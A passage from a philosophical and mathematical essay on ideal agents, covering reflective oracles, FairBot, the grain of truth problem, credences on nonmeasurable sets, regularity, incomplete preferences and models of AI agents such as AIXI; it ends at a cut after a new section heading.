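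### The cost of continuity

Some researchers doubt that agents should have continuous policies, because continuity prevents perfect play in Matching Pennies. In this game, two players each show heads or tails. Ann wins if the coins match, and Bob wins if they do not. If Ann can see that Bob shows heads with probability 0.51, her best reply is to always show heads. If the probability is 0.49, it is to always show tails. To be perfect, her policy must therefore jump as Bob's probability passes 1/2.

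The objection is correct, but the loss can be as small as we like. Suppose Ann always shows tails if Bob's probability of heads is below 0.46 and always shows heads if it is above 0.54, and in between her own probability of heads rises in a straight line from 0 to 1. Her loss is greatest when Bob's probability is 0.48 or 0.52. At 0.52, she shows heads with probability 0.75 and wins with probability

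0.52 × 0.75 + 0.48 × 0.25 = 0.51,

when she could have won with probability 0.52. A steeper line reduces the loss further. But a theory of ideal agents should preferably let them choose a best reply when there is one.

### FairBot and UnfairBot

Garrabrant also posed a stronger problem, which is to find a space of agents where, however we continuously assign policies to agents, at least one agent already has the policy assigned to it. Any solution also solves the original problem, because we can assign any single policy to every agent, and some agent must then already have it.

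Garrabrant was motivated by an agent called FairBot, which treats each agent as that agent treats it. One can look for it by assigning each agent *B* the policy of cooperating with any agent *A* with the same probability that *A* cooperates with *B*. An agent whose policy is the one assigned to it is a FairBot. A similar assignment yields UnfairBot, which cooperates with probability 1 − *p* when the other agent cooperates with it with probability *p*.

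If agents could only cooperate or defect, FairBot and UnfairBot could not both exist. FairBot would cooperate with UnfairBot if and only if UnfairBot cooperated with it, and UnfairBot would cooperate if and only if FairBot did not. Mal and Ben's desires lead to the same contradiction, since Ben wants Mal's desire satisfied and Mal wants Ben's frustrated. If agents can cooperate with intermediate probabilities, both conditions hold when each agent cooperates with probability 1/2. When FairBot meets a copy of itself, any probability of cooperation satisfies its definition.

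### Reflective oracles

Garrabrant observed that a true FairBot already exists in a framework where agents are programs and policies must be computable in an extended sense, rather than continuous. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced the idea, and jessicata (2015) summarizes it in *Forum Digest*. It came from a problem with Solomonoff induction, an idealized, uncomputable method for predicting any sequence that a program could generate. If the environment contains a predictor of this kind, no ordinary program generates what happens, so the method's guarantee of accuracy no longer applies.

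A reflective oracle is a device that programs can consult. It answers questions of the form "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than *p*?", where the program may flip coins and may consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than *p* and no if it is less than *p*. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random, with any chance of a yes.

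The random answers prevent contradictions. A program can obtain its own source code by a standard technique, so it can query whether it will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no.

| How often the oracle answers yes | Probability that the program outputs 1 | Do the rules permit this? |
|---|---|---|
| always | 0 | no, the answer should always be no |
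| three times in four | 1/4 | no, the answer should always be no |
| half the time | 1/2 | yes |
| never | 1 | no, the answer should always be yes |

Every reflective oracle must therefore answer yes to this question exactly half the time. If the question were about a probability of 0.3 instead, the oracle would have to answer yes 70% of the time, and the program would output 1 with probability 0.3.

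The rules also have to cover programs that may run forever without output. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never stops. The oracle must answer yes for any *p* below 0.3 and no for any *p* above 0.5. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) uses an oracle that answers as if the program output 1 with some definite probability between 0.3 and 0.5. This effectively divides the cases where the program never stops between the outputs 1 and 0.

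The proof that reflective oracles exist uses a generalization of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. A proposed set of oracle answers determines how every program behaves, and that behavior determines which answers are correct. A reflective oracle is a fixed point of this process. Bauer and Hanson's special sequence comes from a theorem of the same type.

### A program for every policy

Eisenstat used reflective oracles to answer a computable version of Garrabrant's problem. Each program that can consult a given reflective oracle gets a number, and a policy here is a function from these numbers to probabilities. A program implements a policy if, given any number *n*, it always stops and outputs 1 with the probability the policy assigns to *n*. The aim is a table that contains every policy some program implements, and whose entries a single program can reproduce.

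The obstacle is that some programs do not always stop, and no general method can identify them. Eisenstat's totalizing lemma avoids this problem by converting each program into one that stops with probability 1. The new program outputs 0 with at least the old program's probability, and likewise for 1. If the old program always stopped, its two probabilities already sum to 1, so neither can rise and the new program has the same policy.

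The new program searches for the old program's probability of outputting 1 without running the old program. It first asks the oracle whether that probability is greater than 1/2. If the answer is yes, the next question is whether it is greater than 3/4; if no, whether it is greater than 1/4; and so on. After each answer, the new program flips a coin. On heads, it stops and outputs 1 for yes or 0 for no. On tails, it asks the next question. If the old program outputs 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise outputs 0, the search begins as follows.

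| Is the probability greater than this? | Answer | Output if the search stops here | Chance that it stops here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | yes | 1 | 1/2 |
| 3/4 | no | 0 | 1/4 |
| 5/8 | yes | 1 | 1/8 |
| 11/16 | yes | 1 | 1/16 |

After four questions, the probability that the search has stopped with output 1 is 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/16 = 0.6875. This probability approaches 0.7 as the search continues. On average, the program uses only two questions.

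To prove Eisenstat's theorem, let row *i* of the table be the policy of the converted version of program *i*. Every policy that a program can implement with the oracle is the policy of some program that always stops. Converting that program does not change its policy, so the policy appears in the table. A single program can also reproduce every entry by running the search on that entry's row and column.

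A table like this led to a contradiction for ordinary computable functions with values 0 and 1. Here the same reasoning gives a program that, given *n*, outputs 1 minus the output of the converted program *n* on input *n*. This program has a row in the table, and its entry for itself must equal 1 minus that entry, so the entry is 1/2.

Eisenstat also proved the stronger version, so FairBot exists. Given another program's number, FairBot runs the search on how that program responds to FairBot. The search uses the oracle instead of simulating the other program, so two FairBots do not get stuck simulating each other endlessly.

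The oracle also removes the difficulty about Matching Pennies. Suppose Ann shows heads if the oracle answers that Bob's probability of heads is greater than 1/2, and tails otherwise. This is a best reply to every probability, including 0.51 and 0.49. Suppose Bob asks the same question about Ann and does the opposite. If Bob's probability of heads were above 1/2, Ann would always show heads, so Bob would always show tails. If it were below 1/2, Ann would always show tails, so Bob would always show heads. Bob's probability must therefore be exactly 1/2, and by similar reasoning so must Ann's, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium. More generally, jessicata reports that agents who maximize expected utility with a shared reflective oracle play a Nash equilibrium.

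### The grain of truth problem

So far each agent has known which program it is facing, but usually it would have to learn this from experience. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian players in an infinitely repeated game learn to predict each other, and eventually play almost as in a Nash equilibrium, if each player's initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth". Roughly, this means that each player gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use.

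It is difficult to find a set of strategies for which this condition is reasonable. If Ann and Bob both spread their credence over some set and each plays a best reply to those beliefs, the set must also contain their best replies. The set of all computable strategies generally fails this requirement, because the best reply to uncertainty about all of them may not be computable. The set of all strategies contains every best reply, but it is uncountable, and no player can give positive probability to each of uncountably many strategies.

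Kalai and Lehrer gave a small example of a set of strategies that contains a best reply to any credences a player has over the set. In their example, which is for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each strategy cooperates until a certain round, or forever, but switches to permanent defection as soon as anyone defects. For many years nobody found a much richer example, and several theorems gave reason to doubt that one existed.

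Wyeth and colleagues use the set of all strategies that programs can compute with a given reflective oracle. This set is countable and includes every computable strategy. A program can list it because the oracle settles what happens when a program does not stop. The set contains a mixed strategy that serves as a prior over all the others. For each strategy in the set there is a positive constant, say 1/1000, such that the mixture gives every course of play at least 1/1000 of the probability that the strategy gives it. A player who starts with the mixture as her prior will therefore learn to predict any opponent whose strategy is in the set.

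The set also contains best replies to these beliefs. To compare two actions, a program could estimate the expected utility of each, but if they are exactly equal, no estimate will ever establish this. So the program asks the oracle about another program, which outputs 1 with probability

1/2 + (utility of the first action − utility of the second)/2,

where all utilities are between 0 and 1. If the first action is better, this probability is above 1/2 and the oracle must answer yes. If the second is better, the oracle must answer no. If the two are equal, the oracle may answer at random, which does no harm because either action is then a best reply.

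Wyeth and colleagues prove two main convergence results. In the first, the players know the game, which is computable and repeats forever, but not each other's strategies. If they all start with the mixture and maximize expected utility, then for any margin of error, their play will, with probability 1, eventually stay within that margin of an approximate Nash equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, players who care almost entirely about the current round end up choosing heads and tails about equally often. This randomness comes from the oracle's answers when the two actions are equally good, rather than from any intention to randomize.

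In the second result, the players do not know the game either, and the game need not repeat. They may not even know that there are other players. Maximizing expected utility is no longer enough, because a player who believes that exploring is dangerous may never discover that she is wrong. The players therefore use Thompson sampling. Each player picks a hypothesis at random according to her current credences, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. For any computable game and any margin of error, the probability that each player's strategy is within that margin of a best reply approaches 1. Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein published a version of this result in 2016. According to Wyeth and colleagues, that paper did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's problem, where players maximize expected utility.

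The strategies in the second result are limit-computable, which means that a program can produce a series of estimates that eventually settle on the right answer, although nobody can tell in general how close the current estimate is. For example, a program can predict that another program will run forever, and change its prediction if that program stops. The prediction is eventually right and changes at most once, but as long as it has not changed, we cannot be sure that it never will. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, and so are the strategies that rely on them.

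John Nachbar had proved that no set of strategies can meet four conditions together. One condition is that for every randomizing strategy in the set, the set also contains a deterministic strategy whose actions the randomizing one always takes with more than some fixed probability. A diagonal argument shows that Wyeth and colleagues' set fails this condition. The set contains a strategy that, in round *n*, queries the oracle for what program *n* would do and then does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the set is some program *n*, and in round *n* this strategy never takes the same action as that program.

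Dean Foster and Peyton Young had a different objection. If each payoff in Matching Pennies is altered by a small random real number, then with probability 1 neither player finds the two actions exactly equally good. The players therefore never randomize, so they either fail to predict each other or fail to take advantage of their predictions. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their set is countable and does not allow arbitrary real alterations. This is a real restriction, because a single reflective oracle can handle only countably many games, and a randomly altered game falls outside its range with probability 1.

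*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents that predict their own actions as well as everything else. Each of an agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent, and the hypotheses cover every computable universe. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, it can therefore expect the copy to cooperate if it does, which can give it a reason to cooperate even though standard game theory recommends defecting. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such agents converge on behaviour that is nearly optimal by their own beliefs, including their beliefs about how their choices relate to those of others.

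### What this approach gives up

With a reflective oracle, there is an agent for every policy that a program can compute using the oracle. There are only ℵ₀ programs but 2^ℵ₀ functions from whole numbers to [0, 1], so almost all policies still have no agent. One such policy is to cooperate for certain with any agent that cooperates with itself with probability at most 1/2, and to defect for certain against all others. An agent with this policy would cooperate with itself for certain if it cooperated with itself with probability at most 1/2, and would defect against itself for certain otherwise, which is a contradiction in both cases.

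A program can try to follow this policy by querying the oracle about whether the probability is greater than 1/2. It succeeds except when the probability is exactly 1/2, which is the case when it meets itself. The oracle thus provides agents for policies of this sort only if their behaviour at the threshold can be random. Cantor's argument would apply again to an agent that had to give a definite answer in every case.

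No ordinary program can replace the oracle, even if it can flip coins. If one could, we could calculate every entry of Eisenstat's table to within 0.1 by working through enough of the possible coin flips. A program could then estimate the entry in row *n* and column *n*, and output 1 if the estimate was below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. Its output would differ from the true entry for every *n*, so its policy would be missing from a table that is supposed to contain it. Limit-computable approximations to an oracle avoid this contradiction because nobody knows when they have become accurate enough to use.

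The players must also share one oracle, and Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see what would justify this assumption. They suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. The assumption matters because different reflective oracles can give different answers. When two FairBots meet, one oracle can consistently predict that both will cooperate, and another that both will defect. If Ann's FairBot uses the first oracle and Bob's uses the second, Ann's cooperates and Bob's defects, so both predictions are wrong.

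## Whether an ideal agent must have a credence and a preference for everything

An agent has no opinion on many sets of worlds if its credences cover only selected events or its policy must be computable. This is a defect only if ideal rationality requires an opinion on every set. An agent can meet that requirement if it is certain that one particular world is actual, because it then has a credence of 0 or 1 in every set. But if an agent spreads its credence evenly over uncountably many worlds, having a credence in every set conflicts with other principles that also seem to be requirements of rationality.

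### Extending credences to every set

Suppose a pointer spins and stops at a random point on a circle, and Ann begins with credences only about which quarter it stops in, 1/4 for each. If her credences need only be finitely additive, she can extend them to every set of points. A set inside the first quarter can have any credence from 0 to 1/4. A set that contains the first quarter and part of the second can have any credence from 1/4 to 1/2. In general, her credence in a new proposition must be at least as high as her credence in any proposition that implies it, and no higher than her credence in any proposition it implies. She can choose a value within these limits, extend her credences to the combinations of the new set with the old ones, and move to the next set. The axiom of choice guarantees that some credence function results from doing this for all the sets.

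Giuseppe Vitali showed in 1905 that an agent can't have a credence for every set of points on a circle if her credences must be countably additive and must not change when we rotate a set. We put two points in the same family if the distance between them is a rational fraction of a full turn, then use the axiom of choice to pick one point from each family, forming a set *V*. Rotating *V* by every rational fraction of a turn gives countably many sets that do not overlap and together cover the circle. These sets must all have the same credence because they are rotations of *V*. Their credences should add up to 1, but the total is 0 if each credence is 0 and infinite if each is positive.

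Finite additivity permits Ann to give *V* and each of its rotations credence 0, as in a fair lottery over the whole numbers. Li (2025), in *Are nonmeasurable sets significant for epistemology?*, notes that there are finitely additive credences on all subsets of the line that agree with length and respect symmetry. On the surface of a sphere, however, even finite additivity is too much to ask. Goodsell and Nebel, in *Symmetry, Invariance, and Imprecise Probability*, use a theorem that Raphael Robinson proved in 1947. The surface divides into four sets *A*, *B*, *C* and *D* such that

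- *B* is a rotation of *B*, *C* and *D* combined
- *C* is a rotation of *A*, *B* and *C* combined

If rotating a set doesn't change its credence, *B* has the same credence as *B*, *C* and *D* together, so *C* and *D* have credence 0. Likewise, *C* has the same credence as *A*, *B* and *C* together, so *A* and *B* have credence 0. The whole sphere then has credence 0.

### When every world has credence 0

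Ann might give up symmetry and require only that her credences be countably additive and that no single world have positive credence. Stanisław Ulam proved that she still cannot assign a credence to every set of worlds if there are ℵ₁ worlds, the smallest uncountable number.

His proof relies on the fact that at most countably many mutually exclusive propositions can have positive credence. At most ten can have a credence of 1/10 or more, because eleven would add up to more than 1. In general, at most *n* can have a credence of 1/*n* or more. Every positive credence is at least 1/*n* for some *n*, so these finite sets, one for each *n*, together include every proposition with positive credence.

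We can arrange the ℵ₁ worlds in an order where only countably many come before any given world. For each world, we can then number the earlier ones so that no two have the same number. For any world *v* and number *n*, there is a proposition that the actual world comes after *v* and that *v* has the number *n* in the actual world's numbering.

1. Keep *v* fixed and let *n* vary. These propositions cover every world after *v*, which leaves out only countably many worlds. The worlds left out have a total credence of 0, so at least one of the propositions has positive credence.
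2. Choose a number *n* of this kind for each *v*. There are uncountably many worlds but only countably many numbers, so we must choose the same *n* for uncountably many worlds.
3. The propositions for those worlds and that *n* are mutually exclusive, because no list uses a number twice. So uncountably many mutually exclusive propositions have positive credence, which is impossible.

If the continuum hypothesis is true, there are exactly ℵ₁ points on a circle, and Ann cannot assign credences to all sets of them in this way. Suitable credences may exist for some larger number of worlds. The smallest such number, if there is one, is a real-valued measurable cardinal. Li explains that if it is no larger than 2^ℵ₀, then the ordinary credences based on length extend to every set of points on the circle, though not symmetrically. But it must then be larger than ℵ₁, ℵ₂, ℵ₃ and so on, and it cannot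 be the next infinite number after any other. If the standard axioms of set theory are consistent, they do not imply that a real-valued measurable cardinal exists. If none does, the only countably additive credence functions on all sets of worlds are those that put all their weight on countably many worlds.

The philosopher Daniel Hoek has used this mathematics to argue that the continuum hypothesis is false. Suppose a lamp sometimes lights when the pointer stops, and a scientist estimates its chance of lighting from a thousand trials. She compares hypotheses such as "the chance is 80%" by how probable they make her results. Hoek argues that if some events had no chance at all, she would also have to consider the hypothesis that the lamp's lighting has none. That hypothesis does not make any result probable or improbable, so she could not rule it out, and her method would be unreliable. Since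 the method is reliable, he concludes that every set of points has a chance, which by Ulam's theorem implies that the continuum hypothesis is false.

Li replies that failing to rule out a hypothesis is different from finding that it fits the data equally well. Any finite set of data is compatible with many hypotheses that scientists reasonably ignore. He also points out that Ulam's theorem depends on the axiom of choice, which the scientist's success does not support. In 1970, assuming that a certain large cardinal exists, Robert Solovay showed that set theory with a weaker axiom of choice has a model where every set of real numbers has a well-defined length. In that model every set of points on the circle has a chance, even though the continuum hypothesis holds in the form that every uncountable set of real numbers is as large as the whole line.

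### Positive credence for every possibility

Regularity is the principle that a rational agent gives positive credence to everything she considers possible. An agent who considers uncountably many worlds possible cannot satisfy it. At most countably many mutually exclusive propositions can have positive credence, so she must give credence 0 to all but countably many of those worlds. If she considers only countably many worlds possible, she can satisfy regularity by giving them credences 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

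Easwaran examines the main arguments for regularity. One is that Ann could never raise a credence of 0 if she responds to evidence by rescaling her credences in the possibilities that remain. Another is that if she has credence 0 that a coin will land heads forever, then a bet that pays $1 if it does is worth $0 to her. She should therefore be willing to give the bet away, although she might lose by doing so and could not gain.

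Easwaran answers that an agent's credences are not the only part of the model that can guide her. The set of worlds she considers possible distinguishes possible propositions with credence 0 from impossible ones, and it can break the tie in the betting case. She can also have conditional credences that are not ratios of her unconditional credences. For example, she can have credence 0 that a dart will land exactly on the vertical line through the centre of a board, but credence 1/2 that it will land in the upper half if it lands on that line. So she can learn something that had credence 0 and go on reasoning. Infinitesimal credences do not solve the recovery problem anyway, because evidence with an ordinary positive credence never raises an infinitesimal credence to an ordinary one.

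Infinitesimals also conflict with symmetry. Timothy Williamson imagines two fair coins, each tossed once a second forever, with the second coin starting one second after the first. The two coins seem equally likely to land heads every time. The second coin also seems as likely to land heads every time as the first coin is to land heads on every toss after its first, since those tosses happen at the same moments. But the first coin is half as likely to land heads on every toss as on every toss after its first. So the probability of all heads is half of itself, and must be 0. A defender of regularity has to reject one of the two judgments of equal likelihood.

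Hofweber's *Cardinality Arguments Against Regular Probability Measures* also presents a cardinality argument against regularity by Alexander Pruss. Any number system with infinitesimals has some number of members, *κ*. If there are more than *κ* worlds, they can be arranged in an order where every non-empty set of worlds has a first member. For each world, there is a proposition that the actual world comes earlier in the order. Each of these propositions is true wherever the ones before it are true, and at other worlds too, so by regularity and finite additivity it must have a higher credence. This requires more than *κ* different credences, but the system has only *κ*. Alan Hájek thought that this result "clinches the case" against regularity.

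Hofweber objects that the argument fixes the number system first and then looks for a set of worlds too large for it, which is not how we measure other things. Whole numbers are good for counting finite collections, even though they cannot count the collection of all whole numbers. He proposes choosing the number system after the worlds. For any set of worlds, there is a number system with infinitesimals and a finitely additive credence function that uses it to give every non-empty subset a positive credence. The function can also be chosen to agree with any given real-valued credence function to within an infinitesimal.

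His reply succeeds against Pruss's argument, but it does not provide a world for every credence that Ann could have. Suppose there are ℵ₀ worlds, labelled with the fractions so that each fraction is used exactly once. For each real number *r*, take the set of worlds whose labels are below *r*. There are 2^ℵ₀ of these sets, and of any two, one strictly contains the other, so a regular credence function gives them 2^ℵ₀ different values. But Ann's credence in rain has only one value in each world, so it has at most ℵ₀ values across all the worlds. The same is true for any infinite number of worlds, because there is always a chain of nested sets with more members than there are worlds. A larger number system gives Ann enough values for all the sets, but it does not add worlds in which her credence in rain could have those values.

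### Three policies for awkward sets

Ann can have no credence in sets such as *V*, have an imprecise credence in them, or give up countable additivity.

| Policy | Credence that the pointer stops in *V* | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Leave a gap | none | no answer to questions that depend on *V* |
| Use an interval | from 0 to some positive number, which may be 1 | breaks plausible rules for comparing likelihoods |
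| Require only finite additivity | 0, if she respects symmetry | permits sure losses from infinitely many bets, and does not work on the sphere unless she also gives up symmetry |

**Gaps.** Li defends the first policy. He agrees that some gaps lead to mistakes. Suppose the lamp lights exactly when the pointer stops in the first eighth of the circle, but Ann considers only hypotheses about quarters. Her best hypothesis is that it lights in the first quarter, and half of her predictions that it will light are wrong. She should consider smaller regions. But Li argues that gaps for sets like *V* are harmless because nobody could use a hypothesis about such a set. Even someone who could measure the pointer's position with infinite precision could not tell whether it was in *V*, since the axiom of choice implies that *V* exists without specifying its members. He adds that the mathematics behind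 probability and statistics requires only the weaker axiom that holds in Solovay's model, where there are no such sets. He regards these sets as a by-product of the tools that mathematicians happen to use.

Li concedes that his argument about measurement is irrelevant to a godlike agent who can use arbitrary choice functions. He prefers a more limited idealization, on which agents can make infinitely many choices in sequence but not uncountably many at once. That is a reasonable model of an ideal scientist, but someone who thinks idealization should remove every limit on an agent's abilities will want a different reason for the gaps.

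Isaacs, Hájek and Hawthorne, in *Non-Measurability, Imprecise Credences, and Imprecise Chances*, argue that an imprecise probability is much better than none. One of their reasons, which Li discusses, is that a gap in an agent's credences spreads to other propositions. Suppose Ann is certain that the lamp lights if and only if the pointer stops in *V*. Any credence that the lamp will light would also be her credence in *V*. She can have no credence in *V*, because *V* is non-measurable, so she can have none about the lamp either. Li answers that Ann should not have a credence in the "if and only if" claim, since it causes the same trouble as *V*. Li's answer is less convincing if someone Ann has every reason to trust has just told her that the claim is true.

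**Intervals.** Isaacs and colleagues propose that Ann's credence in an awkward set should be an interval. Thong (2023) explains in *Consequences of Assigning Non-Measurable Sets Imprecise Probabilities* that the lower end is the least upper bound of her credences in the ordinary sets inside it, and the upper end is the greatest lower bound of her credences in the ordinary sets that contain it. Ann used these same limits to extend her credences, but now she keeps the whole range instead of choosing a value from it. One set might have the interval from 0.25 to 0.75 and another from 0 to 0.0001, a difference that would be lost if Ann had no credence in either set. Rotating a set does not change its interval.

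Thong proves that in three dimensions this proposal must break one of two rules. The first is that if *X* is at most as likely as *Y*, and *Y* at most as likely as *Z*, then *X* is at most as likely as *Z*. The second is that adding the same separate possibility to two propositions does not change which is more likely. Goodsell and Nebel show that the second rule is enough to create a problem. If rotation makes no difference, *B* is as likely as *B*, *C* and *D* combined. Adding *A* to both makes *A* and *B* together as likely as the whole sphere, so *C* and *D* together are as likely as the empty set. Similar reasoning from the other rotation makes *C* and *D* together as likely as the whole sphere. Because this argument compares likelihoods without using numbers, replacing numbers with intervals cannot answer it.

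Both rules hold on the more usual account of imprecise credence, where Ann has a set of ordinary credence functions and considers one proposition at most as likely as another if all the functions agree. But Thong's theorem implies that she cannot then consider every region exactly as likely as its rotations. Isaacs and colleagues reject this account in any case.

Dorr's *Does non-measurability favour imprecision?* raises a problem about learning. God tosses a fair coin to decide which of two spinners to give Ann. Each has a lamp. The ordinary spinner's lamp lights when it lands in a certain third of the circle, and the strange spinner's lights when it lands in a set whose interval runs from 0 to 1. Ann spins thirty times and the lamp lights ten times, as one would expect from the ordinary spinner. Dorr thinks she should obviously become more confident that she has the ordinary one.

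With intervals that match the chances, she cannot. Every sequence of results from the strange spinner has a lower chance of 0 and an upper chance of 1. If the lamp stays off on *m* of *n* spins, her lower credence that she has the ordinary spinner becomes

2^*m* / (2^*m* + 3^*n*).

Her lower credence that she has the ordinary spinner starts at 1/2 and falls to 1/4 if the lamp lights on the first spin, or to 2/5 if it does not. After the thirty spins it is about five in a billion, while her upper credence is 1. No results could bring the lower credence back to 1/2. If she instead gives the strange lamp a precise chance of 1/2 on each spin, independently of the others, her credence that she has the ordinary spinner rises from 0.5 to about 0.85. The choice of 1/2 is arbitrary, but it lets her learn from what she sees. Li rejects Dorr's judgment because it seems natural only in light of the law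 of large numbers, which applies only to sets with well-defined probabilities. He accepts that experiments could not rule out the strange spinner.

**Finite additivity.** An agent who gives up countable additivity can have a precise credence in everything, but she becomes open to a sure loss. Suppose she has credence 0 that any given ticket will win a fair lottery over the whole numbers. She should be glad to sell, for 50 cents, a bet that pays $100 if ticket 1 wins, then the same bet on ticket 2 for 25 cents, and so on, halving the price each time. She collects $1 in total and pays $100 whichever ticket wins. Easwaran points out that this argument supports countable additivity but no stronger kind. If she sold bets on uncountably many tickets at positive prices, the prices would add up to infinity, so she would not be certain to lose. Li regards it as unsettled whether rationality requires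 countable additivity. One can also doubt that rationality requires an agent to accept infinitely many bets together just because she would accept each one.

On the sphere, an agent who wants a precise credence in every region must give up symmetry as well as countable additivity. Goodsell and Nebel recommend doing so because they find it overwhelmingly plausible that any set of landing points is at least as likely as each of its subsets, whether or not the sets have a well-defined area. An agent who lacks credences in some sets cannot make this judgment about all of them. Goodsell and Nebel also consider a weaker principle, that rotating two regions together never changes which is more likely. This principle is compatible with the rule about adding a separate possibility, but it implies that some regions are not comparable in likelihood. They think it provides the best argument for imprecise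 probability, but they reject it because it conflicts with ordinary reasoning about likelihood, such as the judgment that a particle will probably land on red if 999 of 1,000 equal segments are red.

So Ann can assign a credence to every set only by giving up some principle that seems at least as much a part of rationality as having all those credences. This is a good reason to doubt that rationality requires her to have them all. Gaps in her credences do the most harm when she learns something that connects an awkward set to an ordinary question. Then it may be better to give up symmetry for that set than to have no opinion about the lamp.

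### Preferences over everything

The corresponding requirement for preferences is the completeness axiom, which states that for any two options, an agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them. If Ann has no credence in *V*, a bet that pays $1 if the pointer stops in *V* has no expected utility, and her credences don't determine whether she should prefer it to a certain 50 cents. She need not be indifferent either. Someone who is indifferent between two options will choose whichever one we add a cent to, but an extra cent may not help Ann decide. An agent with interval credences is in a similar position. Dorr mentions an account by Peter Walley on which the difference between an agent's lower and upper credences amounts to the difference between the most she would pay for a bet and the least she would sell it for. If the interval for *V* runs from 0 to 1, she may refuse to buy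 or sell the bet at any price between $0 and $1.

Completeness over all possible options also conflicts with symmetry, as Goodsell and Nebel show with another argument by Pruss. They use a sphere, but the argument also works for a circle. Repeated turns through an angle that is an irrational fraction of a full turn never return to the same point, so they divide the circle into sequences of points that go on forever in both directions. We choose a starting point in each sequence and offer Ann an option that pays $50 if the pointer stops there. The option pays a little more with each step forward, without ever reaching $100, and a little less with each step back. A second option pays at each point what the first pays one step forward.

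For simplicity, suppose that prizes can differ by any fraction of a cent. The second option pays more wherever the pointer stops, so Ann should prefer it. But it is the first option with all the prizes rotated by the same angle, so if the spinner is fair, neither option should be better. She can reject one of these two principles or refuse to rank the options. The conflict does not arise if she considers only options whose payoffs have a well-defined average, because rotating the prizes leaves that average unchanged and so cannot make the payoff higher everywhere.

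Savage's theory requires a ranking of every act, so it does not allow this restriction. Pivato and Vergopoulos (2018), in *Subjective expected utility with topological constraints*, develop a theory that requires less. Their example is a farmer who must choose what to plant before knowing the weather. A slight change in the weather makes only a slight difference to the crop, so every act available to the farmer is a continuous function from weather to yields. They object that consistency with preferences about impossible acts should not determine what the farmer prefers among possible ones. Nobody could observe preferences about impossible acts either, since nobody can offer the farmer an act that cannot be performed.

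They restrict events too. Suppose a thermometer shows the temperature to the nearest degree. It shows 24 for temperatures between 23.5 and 24.5, and 25 for those between 24.5 and 25.5, but at exactly 24.5 it could show either. So the farmer can learn that the temperature is in one of these ranges, but not that it is exactly 24.5. The events in the theory are regular open sets, which contain none of their boundary points and have no isolated points missing from inside them. To combine two events with "or", we take their union and fill in any missing points. For example, the numbers between 0 and 1 and those between 1 and 2 combine into all the numbers between 0 and 2, including 1.

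These restrictions rule out much of what Savage relied on. He derived an agent's credences from her preferences among simple bets, but a bet that pays $1 if it rains and nothing otherwise jumps at the boundary, so it is not a continuous act. He also built new acts by following one act if an event happens and another if it does not, which usually creates a jump. Pivato and Vergopoulos therefore use axioms about preferences among continuous acts after each possible observation. They prove that, under suitable conditions on the states, preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if they maximize expected utility. The utility function is continuous and unique apart from rescaling, and there is a unique countably additive credence function on the Borel sets, along with a rule for handling the boundaries between observations. Continuous acts can determine these credences because an act whose payoff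 is $1 well inside a region and falls steeply to nothing near its edge is almost a bet on that region.

The farmer can therefore have definite credences in all the Borel sets without ranking every act. This defence of incomplete preferences does not depend on the farmer's mental limits, because even a farmer with unlimited memory could not plant a crop whose yield depended on whether the temperature belonged to a set like *V*. But it applies only where the states have a useful notion of closeness. If no state is close to any other, every act is continuous and every set of states is a regular open set, so the restrictions exclude nothing.

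## What the limits mean for specifying an AI agent's beliefs and goals

The standard mathematical models of AI agents do not include Kaplan's principle, so his argument does not refute them. Some general claims about what AI systems could want come closer to the principle. Most of this work is not about cardinality, so one has to work out the consequences of cardinality from the definitions.

### Agents outside their worlds

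In a Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning, the world is always in one of a set of states. The agent chooses an action, and the state and the action determine the probabilities of the next state. A reward function assigns a reward to each state, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as possible. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) uses an example based on the video game Pac-Man, in which the agent is killed by a ghost, eats an apple or eats a cherry. Its utility function can assign any real numbers to these three outcomes, so there are 2^ℵ₀ utility functions. This causes no difficulty because the outcomes, like the farmer's two states of rain and dry, do not include what the agent wants.

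Marcus Hutter's AIXI, from 2000, is a model of an ideal agent that can learn to act in a very wide range of environments. At each step, the agent sends an action and the environment returns an observation and a reward. AIXI starts with positive credence in every environment that a program could generate (more exactly, every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below), and it gives more credence to those with shorter programs. It updates these credences after each response and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares AIXI to Alexei, a video game player. Alexei can hold every possible game in his mind, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game.

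Even with two actions and four possible responses, there are 2^ℵ₀ possible environments, and AIXI considers only ℵ₀ of them. A larger class would be of little use to a Bayesian agent, because it can give positive credence to only countably many competing hypotheses.

Kaplan's argument requires worlds that determine the agent's attitudes. An environment only determines what responses any series of actions would get, regardless of who chose the actions. We could instead treat each history of actions and responses as a world, because AIXI's starting credences and the history so far do determine its current credences. With two actions and four responses, each turn has eight possible outcomes, so there are 8^10 possible histories after ten turns. AIXI therefore has at most about 1.07 billion possible credence functions at that point. This limit is no objection to AIXI, because the theory specifies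 what an agent should believe given its evidence and doesn't require every credence function to be the right response to some evidence.

AIXI has a more serious problem with other agents like itself. As Meulemans and colleagues explain, AIXI is not computable, so an environment that contains another AIXI is outside the class that AIXI considers. Cardinality does not prevent us from adding that environment, since the class would remain countable. But adding it changes the agent. Suppose Bob's hypotheses about Ann leave out her actual strategy. If we add it, Bob's beliefs change, and his new best reply may be a strategy that Ann has not considered. Adding that to Ann's hypotheses may change her strategy, and so on. This is the grain of truth problem, which reflective oracles solve.

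### Agents inside their worlds

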